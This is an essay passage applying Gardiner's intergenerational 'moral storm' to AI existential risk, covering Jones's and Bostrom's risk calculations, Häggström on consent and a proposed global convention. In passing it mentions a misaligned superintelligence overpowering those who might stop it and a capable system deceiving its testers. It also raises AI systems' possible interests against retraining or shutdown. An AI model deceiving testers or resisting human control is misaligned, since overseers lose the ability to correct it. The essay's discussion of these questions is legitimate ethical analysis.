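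Gardiner restated the model in 2022 as a sequence of groups, G1, G2, G3 and so on. Each group cares only about its own period and can affect only the groups after it. Each can also engage in front-loaded activities, which benefit it now and burden its successors later. He assumes that the benefits are modest and the burdens severe. G2 bears only the burden from G1, but G4 bears the burdens from G1, G2 and G3, and the total could be catastrophic for groups further along.

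This is the paradigm case of the tyranny of the contemporary. Gardiner thinks we should reject any moral theory that permits it, and that societies need standing protection against it, much as democracies need protection against the tyranny of the majority. The assumption that the benefits are modest is easy to accept when the benefit is somewhat cheaper energy, but much less obvious for AI.

### A worked example

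Suppose each generation gains 10 from some activity and imposes a burden of 30 on every later generation. If the first four all go ahead, they end up as follows:

| Generation | Own gain | Inherited burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| G2 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| G3 | 10 | 60 | −50 |
| G4 | 10 | 90 | −80 |

If all of them had held back, each would have ended at 0. G2, G3 and G4 would have preferred that and G1 would not, which fits PIP1. But by the time G3 can choose, it will end at −50 if it goes ahead and −60 if it holds back, so it goes ahead, which fits PIP2. G1 could have spared the other three generations a total of 90 by giving up 10.

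If the harm sometimes arrives early, G1 has a probability *p* of suffering the 30 itself. Its expected result is then 10 − 30*p*, which is negative if *p* is more than one third. Above that level, G1 holds back out of self-interest alone. If later generations face the same risk from their own activity, they hold back too, and the intergenerational problem goes away. At *p* = 0.2, G1 still expects to gain 4, so it carries on.

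The threshold is the benefit divided by the harm. If G1 stood to gain 25 instead of 10, it would go ahead unless *p* was above 83 per cent. A generation that gave its successors equal weight would refuse in either case, since each successor generation loses 30. So the living may end up exploiting posterity either because they are unlikely to suffer the harm or because they gain so much that they are willing to risk it.

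The example treats G1 as a single agent. A real generation contains rival companies and states, which may race even when their generation as a whole would be better off if they stopped. A high *p* alone therefore does not lessen the global storm.

### Sudden catastrophe, gradual loss and extinction

How well the model fits AI depends on the kind of catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event that causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In the usual scenario, a misaligned superintelligence overpowers everyone who might stop it.

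The first case is a sudden catastrophe that happens within a few years and leaves survivors. The people who built the system would live to suffer the harm along with everyone else, so *p* is high. If they understood the risk and expected only modest benefits, they would have their own reasons to hold back. The intergenerational storm mostly disappears in this case, although later generations would still inherit a ruined world without having had a say.

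A sudden disaster could still come long after the decision that caused it. A system could run safely for fifty years and then fail in an afternoon. The moral storm depends on the delay between the decision and the harm, so an abrupt disaster after a long delay would leave the original decision-makers as safe as a slow one would.

Accumulative risk is a better fit. Kasirzadeh describes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken economies, political institutions and people's trust in each other, until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. Nick Bostrom, who helped build the 2013 race model, had drawn a similar contrast years earlier. Augustine Akah recounts in the Intergenerational Justice Review that Bostrom distinguished "bangs", which are relatively sudden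 disasters, from "whimpers", in which civilisation drifts gradually but irrevocably away from nearly everything we value.

A gradual loss of human control could work in the same way. Companies and governments might hand decisions to AI one at a time because each handover saves money and no single step looks dangerous. After a few decades, few people may know how to do the work themselves, and taking the decisions back would be extremely disruptive. Early users would have saved money and left their successors to live with whatever the systems did.

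Some of what Gardiner says about climate delay seems to carry over to this case. Each generation that fails to act makes the problem bigger, and it also makes change more expensive for the next by investing in more fossil-fuel infrastructure. When he wrote, emissions were growing by about 2 per cent a year, which compounds to 35 per cent in fifteen years. Delay can also harm people who would otherwise have escaped. If the problem would have affected only generations A, B and C, inaction by A may extend it to D and E. Growing dependence on AI could have all of these effects, although nobody has a figure for it like the one for emissions. (The extension to AI is not Gardiner's.)

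The timescale is the weak point, because Kasirzadeh leaves open how much disruption societies can absorb before they reach a critical threshold. Most of the people responsible would still be alive if the collapse came after fifteen years, but not if it took sixty.

Gradual loss also raises the question of how bad things have to get before later generations have a complaint. Anja Karnein would reserve special protection for extreme cases, in which people must permanently devote most of their creative energies to averting a disaster they inherited. Gardiner, defending his proposal for a global convention on future generations, replies with the example of a squandering generation. It inherits a thriving society that it could maintain with little effort, but runs it down for the sake of leisure, taking care to stop just short of Karnein's threshold. He thinks its behaviour is outrageous. On his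 view, people who gave up control of their institutions for convenience could wrong their successors even if those successors lived in reasonable comfort.

Extinction fits the model worst, because it removes the later generations. If G1 gains 10 and then everyone dies, there is no G2 to inherit a burden or pass one on, so nothing accumulates. PIP1 is a claim about almost every generation, and extinction leaves no later generations for it to apply to. Whether we can wrong people by preventing them from ever existing is a difficult question that belongs to the theoretical storm.

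The risk of extinction can still be repeated. Suppose every generation accepts a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity in return for some benefit. Humanity would have a 66 per cent chance of surviving four such generations and a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. Each generation that exists has inherited a functioning world, and perhaps a richer one, so it may have little to blame its predecessors for. This seems rather different from the steady build-up of burdens Gardiner describes. His model would fit better if a slow process destroyed humanity over several generations, because the generations in between would suffer from it.

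### How the verdict depends on timing

We can roughly estimate how the delay affects *p*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rounds the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today to 40 years. If they have a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, the share still alive after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/40). Senior politicians and executives are older than average, so the table also shows a group with 20 years left. Both columns assume the catastrophe is certain to happen.

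| Years until the harm | Still alive, 40 years left on average | Still alive, 20 years left on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 78% |
| 20 | 61% | 37% |
| 30 | 47% | 22% |
| 50 | 29% | 8% |

With the one-third threshold from the worked example, self-interest favours restraint if the harm arrives within about 44 years for the first group, or 22 for the second. A catastrophe 30 years away would therefore divide them. The population as a whole would want to hold back and its leaders would not. (Real death rates rise with age, so the true cut-offs would be somewhat different.)

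Forecasts of when AI could cause a catastrophe range from a few years to several decades, so they fall on both sides of these cut-offs. If the catastrophe is expected within five years, people alive today have plenty at stake and Gardiner's most important storm is largely absent, but if it is expected in fifty, AI looks a lot like climate change. The forecasts also cover only when dangerous systems will arrive. A system that arrived very soon but took thirty years to do its damage would still cause the harm fairly late.

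The probability matters as much as the date. If the catastrophe has an even chance of happening, the cut-offs shrink to about 16 years and 8 years. If it is less than one-third likely, self-interest doesn't favour restraint in this example, however soon the catastrophe might come. A government that doubts the danger may therefore behave like one that expects to be gone before it arrives.

### Would a nearer danger help?

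A danger within our own lifetimes may not be easier to deal with than a more distant one. In *Saved by Disaster?* (2009), Gardiner examined the hope that the threat of abrupt climate change would serve as a sort of fail-safe. If the climate might change abruptly within a few years, the usual economic, psychological and intergenerational causes of delay ought to weaken. But in a scenario he calls On the Cards, the threat gives people a better motive to adapt, and he considers three ways in which adaptation could conflict with the interests of later generations. He warns that the result could be an intergenerational arms race.

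His 2006 article describes how such a race might start. Generation A could act in time to keep generation D below some dangerous climate threshold, but it delays. D is then in such a desperate situation that it protects itself by emitting even more, which harms generation F. If self-defence can ever justify harming innocent people, D may be justified, and F may later have the same justification for harming H. Part of what A did wrong was to put D in that position.

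Suppose, in the worked example, that G2 could escape 20 of its inherited burden through an emergency measure that adds 40 to G3's. G2's result would rise from −20 to 0, and G3's would fall from −50 to −90. G3 would then have an even stronger reason to do the same to G4.

There are possible parallels in AI. A state that feared a rival's system might build a more powerful one to defend itself, leaving later generations to face both systems. Governments might also stop dangerous research in ways that cause trouble later. Bostrom warns that a pause could create a control apparatus that pushes society towards totalitarianism. It could also lead to explosive progress when development resumed, if hardware and algorithms had kept improving in the meantime. In either case, the living would have made themselves safer partly by leaving later people worse off.

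The arms race seems less of a worry, though, before anyone has built the dangerous system. People have to adapt only to what they can no longer prevent, and until the point of no return they can protect both themselves and their successors by not building it. Abrupt climate change is a harder case because past emissions have already made some further warming unavoidable.

An argument that Gardiner rejects for climate change may therefore work better for AI. In a paper on climate diplomacy, Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad suggested that the main barrier to an agreement may be that leaders fail to grasp how serious the risk is. They thought a threat to survival could motivate countries to act out of self-interest. Gardiner objected, much as he did to the stag hunt, that this neglects the conflict between generations. If harm from AI might arrive in ten years, that objection is much weaker,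 and persuading leaders that the danger is real could make a large difference.

The philosopher Toby Ord is optimistic for a similar reason. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says he thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress will make the danger visible. People now have to extrapolate to see it, but closer to superintelligence they would only need to look at what existing systems can do.

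This depends on progress staying gradual. When progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. But if AI systems start improving themselves and progress accelerates sharply, the first company to reach that stage could soon have a lead equal to many years of progress at the earlier pace. That would intensify the race and leave less time for scrutiny. The argument is also stronger for decisive risks than for accumulative ones, where each disruption is small and people may get used to it.

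### Jones on growth and extinction

In the models so far, the benefits of the dangerous activity have been small. Some economists and philosophers think the benefits of AI could be so large that people alive today would rationally accept a considerable risk of extinction to get them. The Stanford economist Jones (2023) calculated in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk would be worth taking under various assumptions.

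In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent for each year that society uses it, compared with about 2 per cent a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a fixed chance, *δ*, of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts American consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. Running the AI for another year makes sense as long as the growth rate is larger than about six times *δ*.

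At *δ* = 2 per cent the expected loss is 12 per cent against a gain of 10, so society should never start. At 1 per cent it is only 6, and society should carry on until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years' consumption. How long that takes depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- At *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society should run the AI for 40 years and make itself 55 times richer, at a one-in-three risk of extinction.
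- At *γ* = 2, well-being has an upper limit that no amount of consumption can exceed. Society should stop after 4.5 years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has run a 4 per cent risk.
- At *γ* = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years and accept a risk of about 2 per cent.

Jones admits that the two values of *δ* are "completely made up". In his second model he avoids the need for them by calculating the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking. He also lets AI improve medicine enough to halve the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He even considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once. These are the largest acceptable risks:

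| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If well-being has an upper limit, infinite wealth is hardly worth more than fast growth, and neither justifies much risk. Longer lives can justify more risk. As Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both are measured in years of life, and extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

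Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, with a discount for later dates, so this isn't simply the living gambling with later generations' future for their own gain. To check how much difference the unborn make, we can redo the calculation without them. This calculation is not Jones's, and it assumes a birth rate of 1 per cent a year, which he doesn't specify. For *γ* = 2 and 10 per cent growth, leaving out the unborn raises the acceptable risk slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 per cent. With longer lives, leaving them out lowers it from 29 per cent to about 22. Future people have more to lose from extinction, but they would also benefit from the medicine.

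Giving the future more weight widens the gap between the results with and without longer lifespans. At *γ* = 2, Jones finds that a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk of a singularity from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same. If lifespans double, it raises the acceptable risk to 91 per cent. His simpler calculation helps explain the increase. If the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long, a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

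Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the utilitarian calculation. Jones points out that his models treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and that many people instinctively feel the two are not equivalent. He also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. A later extension, *The AI Dilemma*, looked at pauses, but an error in its code made it settle on local optima. The 2025 correction found that society should pause under some settings after all.

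All of this assumes that society can decide collectively about AI, which *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if". Even a conscientious planner might get the answer badly wrong, because no one can at present tell the 1 per cent that he would accept from the 2 per cent that he would refuse.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care only about their own lives, deliberately leaving out future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because not building it would not save anyone's life for long.

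His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance of failure, *x*, satisfies

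(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 97 per cent depends heavily on two assumptions. The gain in lifespan is one. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. The other is that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. Discounting future years at 3 per cent annually, a rate that Bostrom uses in his later models, brings the limit for the full 1,400 years down to about 44 per cent. That is still an enormous risk by most people's standards. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the limit would go back up to 72 per cent. (The two discounted figures follow from his set-up but are not his.)

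People could wait while researchers made the technology safer, so a choice between now and never is artificial, as Bostrom says. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. People should wait until the safety gained in another year no longer makes up for the deaths during that year. With Bostrom's figures for lifespan and no discounting, that happens after about nine and a half years, when the risk is down to 19 per cent. Another year would then cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of the people alive would die in that year.

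Bostrom's results are similar. Unless the risk starts out very high and falls slowly, the best delay is usually less than ten years. In his more complicated models, the best course is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, because he expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study the system itself. That pause only works if whoever controls the system is in a position to wait, and he acknowledges that intense competition drives development.

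Gardiner's model gives each generation a single set of interests, but people alive at the same time could have conflicting interests in when AI is launched. The old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they have fewer years to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. He allows that grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but adds that people also love their parents, which is a reason to launch sooner.

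In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. He can object without appealing to later generations, because he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic expected people to cite the paper in support of acceleration even though it disclaims any policy advice. Its author replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that considers only existing people, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. He had planned a second analysis from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but put it off because the paper was already too long.

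### What the living would choose and what posterity would want

That missing analysis would probably give a very different answer. Bostrom mentions that in earlier work, which counted all possible future people, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk.

We can get a rough idea of the difference by giving the decision in the waiting example to a planner who cares only about whether humanity survives. We assume that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of wiping humanity out each year until a successful AI removes them. The deaths of individuals no longer give the planner a reason to hurry, so it should wait about 39 years, until the risk from AI has fallen to 1 per cent. People who cared only about their own lives would launch nearly thirty years earlier and accept a risk of 19 per cent.

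This comes close to the tyranny of the contemporary, even without any delay in the harm. The living would face the same risk of death that they imposed on humanity's future, but they would accept it because they stood to gain centuries of life and had only decades to lose. So the intergenerational storm could still arise even if an AI catastrophe came soon, provided the benefits were big enough.

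This case doesn't fit Gardiner's model exactly, because the benefits would not be front-loaded in his sense. If the gamble on superintelligence succeeded, later generations would inherit the cures too. They would object to the risk their predecessors took to get superintelligence sooner, but not to superintelligence itself. By contrast, a generation that burns coal leaves its successors the carbon even if everything goes as it hoped.

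Governments might not choose as selfish living people would. One participant in the same online discussion argued that Bostrom's framework is more generous than ordinary politics, because voters and governments give little weight to people who might live in future millennia and care relatively little even about living people in other countries. Gardiner says much the same about climate policy. Few voters expect to live for 1,400 years, though, and those who think the promise is unrealistic have no reason to take the gamble.

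*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to run larger ones. It concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A developer who had held back because the risk to himself was too high might go ahead once better techniques lowered it to a level he could accept, even though that level was still far too high for everyone else.

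International agreements are difficult to judge for a similar reason. In a note to his 2006 article, Gardiner distinguishes two commons problems that a generation faces. In one, countries represent only their present citizens, and in the other they represent their future citizens too. The solutions probably differ, so solving the first problem does not show that a generation has any interest in solving the second. In the waiting example, a treaty for a ten-year pause would suit people alive now very well but would be about thirty years too short for later generations.

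## Conceptual arguments about humanity as an agent and the limits of moral theory

A treaty to pause AI, whether for ten years or forty, would require rival states to act together. Gardiner thinks this is at least possible, since agents separated in space can actually become a single agent, as the American states did when they formed a federal government. Generations that never meet, however, can at best act as if they were a single agent, for example when one generation continues a project its predecessors began and hopes its successors will do the same.

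If an AI catastrophe would strike the generation that caused it, everyone who needs to hold back is alive at the same time. Their failure to act together would then be a failure to build institutions. They could not plead that unity was impossible, as generations that never coexist can. (Gardiner does not discuss AI, but this seems to follow from his distinction.)

Agreement between states may be possible in principle but still come too late. If states need thirty years to agree and a dangerous system is ten years away, they are no more able to cooperate in time than separate generations would be. A ban on superintelligence may also have to outlast the people who agree to it. If nobody finds a way to make superintelligence safe, each later generation will have to renew the ban, and the first cannot compel them to. Keeping the ban should still be easier than cutting emissions, because a generation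 that kept it would protect itself as well as its successors.

Who counts as "we" also matters. Di Paola (2013), in *Climate Change and Moral Corruption*, observes that Gardiner's "we" covers agents scattered across space and time whose motives have basically the same structure. He finds that claim about motives realistic but thinks it obscures some morally relevant facts. With AI, one such fact is that most people are not doing anything that could cause the catastrophe. Saying that humanity is failing to restrain itself makes sense for climate change, because nearly everyone emits greenhouse gases, but it makes less sense for AI if a few companies create the danger and everyone else fails to stop them.

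### Who is responsible when institutions fail

If humanity is not yet a single agent, it is unclear who has the duty to make it one. Gardiner, in *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, answers with what he calls the delegated responsibility model:

1. Individuals begin with moral and political responsibilities. They can meet some of these, such as keeping a city safe, only by acting together, or at least much better that way.
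2. They authorise an institution to meet those responsibilities in their name.
3. If they never authorise one, the responsibility stays with them. If the institution fails, the responsibility returns to them, and they must repair it or find another way to do the job.

Gardiner imagines that terrorists have wiped out the security forces in San Francisco. Restoring order is the job of the city, then the state, then the federal government. If all three failed, people in Sacramento would still have a responsibility to press the authorities to do their job, to replace them if that was hopeless, and to avoid profiting from the chaos. Gardiner doubts that they would have to pick up rifles and patrol the streets themselves, although he doesn't rule it out as a last resort.

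The model is partly a reply to the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who warned in 1992 that people might destroy the global environment without anyone being responsible. Commonsense morality offers few grounds for criticizing people who are just getting on with their lives. Gardiner replies that they are free to do so only because they assume some institution is dealing with the wider danger, and that they lose this excuse when none is. He adds that the resulting duty will feel extreme to people whose institutions have worked well until then, since they aren't used to having it.

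Jamieson's puzzle hardly arises for a sudden AI catastrophe, because one company would have built the system. It applies much better to a gradual loss of human control, since millions of people might each hand over a single decision while going about their lives.

Gardiner offers two explanations for the failure to address climate change. Either people delegated the problem to national governments, which failed, or they never delegated it to anyone, because governments were not designed for such problems. Both explanations seem to apply to AI. Protecting citizens from lethal products is ordinary government business, so a government that neglects dangerous AI at home is failing at a job it already has. But nobody has the job of protecting people in one country from a system built in another, and those people have not authorised the company that built it to risk their lives.

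Gardiner concedes that the model is not secure, and credits a rival approach to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. A practical difficulty is that many of the people to whom responsibility returns cannot act on it. A subsistence farmer, for example, has no influence over a frontier developer. Gardiner can explain why she feels powerless, since others may have blocked effective delegation, perhaps by keeping agreements voluntary and weak, building up rival institutions that oppose action, or offering sham solutions that use up political will. In extreme cases, he thinks, they have usurped her power and wronged her. On that view she is not neglecting a duty, because others have taken away her means of carrying it out.

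### The global constitutional convention

Gardiner wants individuals, community groups and governments to exercise the responsibility they still have by calling for a global constitutional convention. His model is the 1787 meeting in Philadelphia that produced the United States Constitution. The convention would recommend the permanent global institutions he favours, but would not govern anyone itself. Gardiner suggests separate representatives for people expected to live in different periods, extending at least centuries and probably millennia ahead.

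Gardiner denies that this would mean a world government. The delegates could divide power among several bodies, as federal systems do, and existing institutions would hold the new ones to account. He also denies that the plan is undemocratic. He thinks many people care about later generations, but that markets and governments with short election cycles do not register their concern. He calls this failure obliviousness, and thinks it contributes more to the tyranny of the contemporary than either ruthlessness or a shallow idea of what is good for us.

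That diagnosis doesn't fit a sudden AI catastrophe very well. A government that ignored a danger to its own living citizens would be failing them as much as future generations. People would lack protection from dangers that start abroad, and delegates representing people in the year 3000 would not obviously provide it. The convention would be more useful for addressing a slow loss of control, or for deciding how long to wait before building superintelligence, where later people's interests may differ from those of the living.

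Anja Karnein thinks the proposal goes too far even for climate change. According to Gardiner, she objects that a body with an open-ended mandate could lose its focus, or give too much weight to guesses about what future people want over the interests of present citizens. She thinks it is fairly clear which policies could do permanent and devastating harm, so she finds bodies with specific goals more promising. In her view, special protection should begin only at a high threshold, when people would face a permanent struggle against an inherited disaster.

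Gardiner replies that the dangers are often far from clear. Scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer largely by luck. Climate change was on the political agenda by the mid-1960s, but researchers took a long time to investigate it thoroughly. Every institution risks bias and overreach, and he suspects self-interest when people treat these risks as decisive only against institutions meant to protect future generations.

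He also thinks the threshold permits too much. If a generation's choices forced its successors into repeated lockdowns of two or three months, with short breaks between them, the burden might not cross the threshold because it would not be permanent. His other example is the squandering generation, which deliberately stops just short of the threshold. Gardiner concludes that we owe later people more than protection from the worst harms, and that the relationship between generations also needs protecting. He does not offer a theory of that relationship, and relies on readers sharing his outrage.

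Most readers probably will, but the example is a stronger objection to the threshold as an account of what we owe than as an account of when we need a powerful global body. A father who squanders the family's money may wrong his children even if no court should have the power to stop him. Karnein could agree that the squanderers behave terribly and still think that a permanent global authority is too dangerous a remedy for anything short of disaster.

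An AI catastrophe would surely be bad enough to meet Karnein's threshold, although her wording needs stretching to cover extinction, because it describes a world that later people inherit. The disagreement would then mostly be about whether to create a body for AI alone or one with a much wider remit. Gardiner has a good reply, because experts dispute which AI systems, if any, would be catastrophic, so it is hard to say in advance which developments a specialised body should stop. The choice of threshold matters more for lesser harms. For example, a comfortable life without control over one's own institutions would probably fall below Karnein's threshold.

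### Whether a convention could keep pace with AI

Critics say that a global convention would take too long to help even with climate change. Gardiner points out that the Philadelphia convention lasted only a few months and that the states ratified and implemented its recommendations within a few years. The UN climate process had already taken more than twenty years when he wrote in late 2016. He also mentions the fall of the Berlin Wall and the peaceful end of apartheid, which many people had thought politically impossible.

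The American precedent is only partly encouraging, because thirteen states that had just fought a war on the same side are an easier case than nearly 200 countries, some of them rivals in AI. The Berlin Wall fell suddenly, but only after standing for 28 years, and even a few years would be too slow if the shortest forecasts are right.

Gardiner also replies that a convention too late to help with climate change could still prevent later intergenerational problems. This assumes that there will be later problems and people to face them. If AI caused human extinction, a convention that met after extinction had become unavoidable would be useless. A late convention could still do some good if the harm came slowly or the first disasters were survivable.

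His suggestion of two tracks seems more useful for AI. He says supporters of the Paris Agreement can keep working through the existing climate process while also calling for a convention. Similarly, the few states that host frontier developers could agree on emergency limits first, and a convention could later make those limits more legitimate and durable. So few states should find it easier to start than the whole world would on climate, though most of the people at risk would have no say in the first agreement.

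Gardiner also asks critics to apply the same standard of feasibility to every proposal. He notes that some plans for limiting warming depend on carbon removal technology that nobody has shown to work at the necessary scale. Someone who calls a convention unrealistic but relies on undiscovered methods for controlling superintelligence is open to the same complaint.

### Whether moral theory is the obstacle

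Even a well-designed convention would need some idea of what to aim for, and the theoretical storm might prevent it from having one. In 2006 Gardiner listed scientific uncertainty, later generations, and nonhuman animals and nature as subjects with which even the best theories have difficulty, but he did not discuss any of them in detail.

In *Climate Change and Justice between Nonoverlapping Generations*, Karnein (2015) says that most conceptual problems of intergenerational justice arise between generations that do not overlap. The article examines three deontological theories, which judge acts by duties and rights as well as by results. The first is based on repaying our predecessors by benefiting our successors, the second on common ownership of the earth, and the third on human rights. Karnein argues that none of the more prominent deontological theories can explain why it is wrong for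 the present generation to do very little about climate change.

Such theories should have less trouble with an AI system that kills people who are already alive, because objecting to that doesn't require an account of the rights of the unborn. Even on intergenerational questions, different theories often agree. Gardiner notes that utilitarians would condemn passing severe burdens to later people for modest benefits, deontologists would see a lack of respect, and virtue ethicists would see self-indulgence or callousness. In the 2006 article, he also wrote that the major ethical arguments all support having rich countries pay most of the early costs of cutting emissions. This agreement did not settle the climate negotiations, so weak theory may not be the main obstacle there either.

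#### Disputed probabilities

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman's decision, as head of OpenAI, whether to release GPT-5. The stakes were vastly higher, and nobody had a reliable figure for the risk.

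OpenAI released the model that August and no catastrophe followed, but this does not show that the gamble was reasonable. Häggström recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their colleagues thought this very unlikely but were not completely certain, and the project went ahead with the first test in July 1945. We now know the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know that at the time.

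Moral theory becomes difficult when the risk is tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that figure very seriously, but is reluctant to forbid the risk on that basis alone, because multiplying very small probabilities by enormous stakes can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, it could rule out crossing a street, which also carries some minute chance of setting off a global disaster.

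The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction we would accept in return for the benefits of AI. He puts his own at 2 per cent, arguing that AI might save us from other threats. Häggström does not give his, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because at 2 per cent per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

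Philosophers can disagree about one-in-a-million risks and still condemn taking a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone to make a useful product. A developer who thinks the risk is negligible disagrees with Häggström about the facts, and better moral theory would not settle that disagreement. Moral theory is more relevant to disagreements with people who accept a high risk because they expect AI to save very many lives, as in the calculations of Jones and Bostrom.

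Suppose experts disagree about the risk, with one group putting it at 20 per cent and another close to zero (the figures are invented). If a government takes a weighted average of the two estimates, the result will be above Aaronson's limit unless the worried group gets less than a tenth of the weight. The government therefore cannot ignore the danger merely because experts disagree, and would have to be very confident that the worried group is wrong.

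Häggström would put the burden of proof on developers. He thinks their current safety tests cannot meet it, because no finite set of tests covers every situation, a capable system might deceive its testers, and testers must expose themselves to the system before they know it is safe. But nobody can prove a new technology harmless, so someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Delay is also risky if Aaronson is right about the other threats.

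#### People who may never exist

Decisions about AI will affect who is born, because they will change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. People living in 2150 under machines that nobody controls would probably not have existed if we had chosen differently. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that we harmed them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Gardiner cites Thomas Schwartz and Derek Parfit for it. He thinks that if the puzzle conflicts with our condemnation of clear intergenerational exploitation, we have more reason to doubt the puzzle than the condemnation.

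Extinction leaves no later people to be better or worse off. One response is to count the lives it would prevent. As Häggström explains, Bostrom's conservative estimate is that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, instead of 8,000 when only people alive today are counted. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning, but has come to see it as "an impractical detour". He sees little point in arguing about people a million years from now if AI might kill us and our families by 2030.

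He is right if the living expect to lose from the gamble, but they might expect to gain. In the earlier waiting example, a planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait nearly thirty years longer for superintelligence than people who cared only about their own lives. Whether the living should accept the longer wait depends on what, if anything, they owe to people who may never exist. We can see that a reckless launch tomorrow would be wrong without settling that question. But the limits of moral theory are an obstacle to deciding how long a pause should last, because that decision does require an answer.

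#### The interests of AI systems

Gardiner's list of difficult subjects includes animals and nature, and AI systems could plausibly be added to it. If some AI systems can suffer, or have desires that matter morally, retraining them or switching them off might wrong them. Avoiding those wrongs could conflict with keeping the systems under human control. There is no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences. Whether a system counts as having interests might also depend on whether a theory bases interests on pleasure and pain or on desires.

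These are hard questions, but they give little reason to build a dangerous system. A system that does not exist yet is in the same position as a person who may never exist, so nobody misses out if we decide not to build it. Concern for AI systems might even favour delay, to avoid creating large numbers of minds that we would mistreat. The conflict becomes more serious once the systems exist. The loss of humanity would still mean that every person then alive had been killed, even if flourishing machines could be said to make up for it.

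#### Risk without consent

The taxi driver at least asked his passengers, but Häggström points out that Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. In medicine, the usual protection is informed consent, where a doctor explains the risks and the patient can refuse.

Häggström admits that informed consent does not transfer easily to large technologies. If everyone had a veto, a single refusal could stop any project that affected many people, and technological progress would halt. Without a veto, some people would face risks they had refused, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be inappropriate to call that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025 he thought neither condition was met. He would want such consent even if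 there were no risk of extinction, because successful AI development could transform every part of society.

American voters could not consent on behalf of people in India or Kenya, though, and no election can include the unborn. A global convention might help to include people in other countries, and its representatives for later generations are an attempt to include the unborn. A majority vote would not settle everything either, since it is doubtful that 51 per cent of people have the right to risk the lives of the other 49 per cent.

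Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and risky surgery runs into the same difficulty. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation is clearly the best bet. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once, including people who had refused. A utilitarian might approve if the odds were good enough, while someone who believes in strong individual rights might refuse at any odds. Better evidence about the odds would not settle this disagreement between moral theories. But both sides can object to a company that has neither shown that the odds are good nor asked for anyone's permission.

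### Kaas on machines and complacency

Kaas's "perfect technological storm" also concerns responsibility, but that of the people who use AI. He starts from machines meant to replace human judgement. Following the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, *The perfect technological storm* distinguishes judgement from "reckoning", or sheer calculating power. AI systems are very good at reckoning, but Kaas thinks they lack the ethical commitment that judgement requires. He fears that people will fall into moral complacency, giving up responsibility for what they decide or do with a machine's help.

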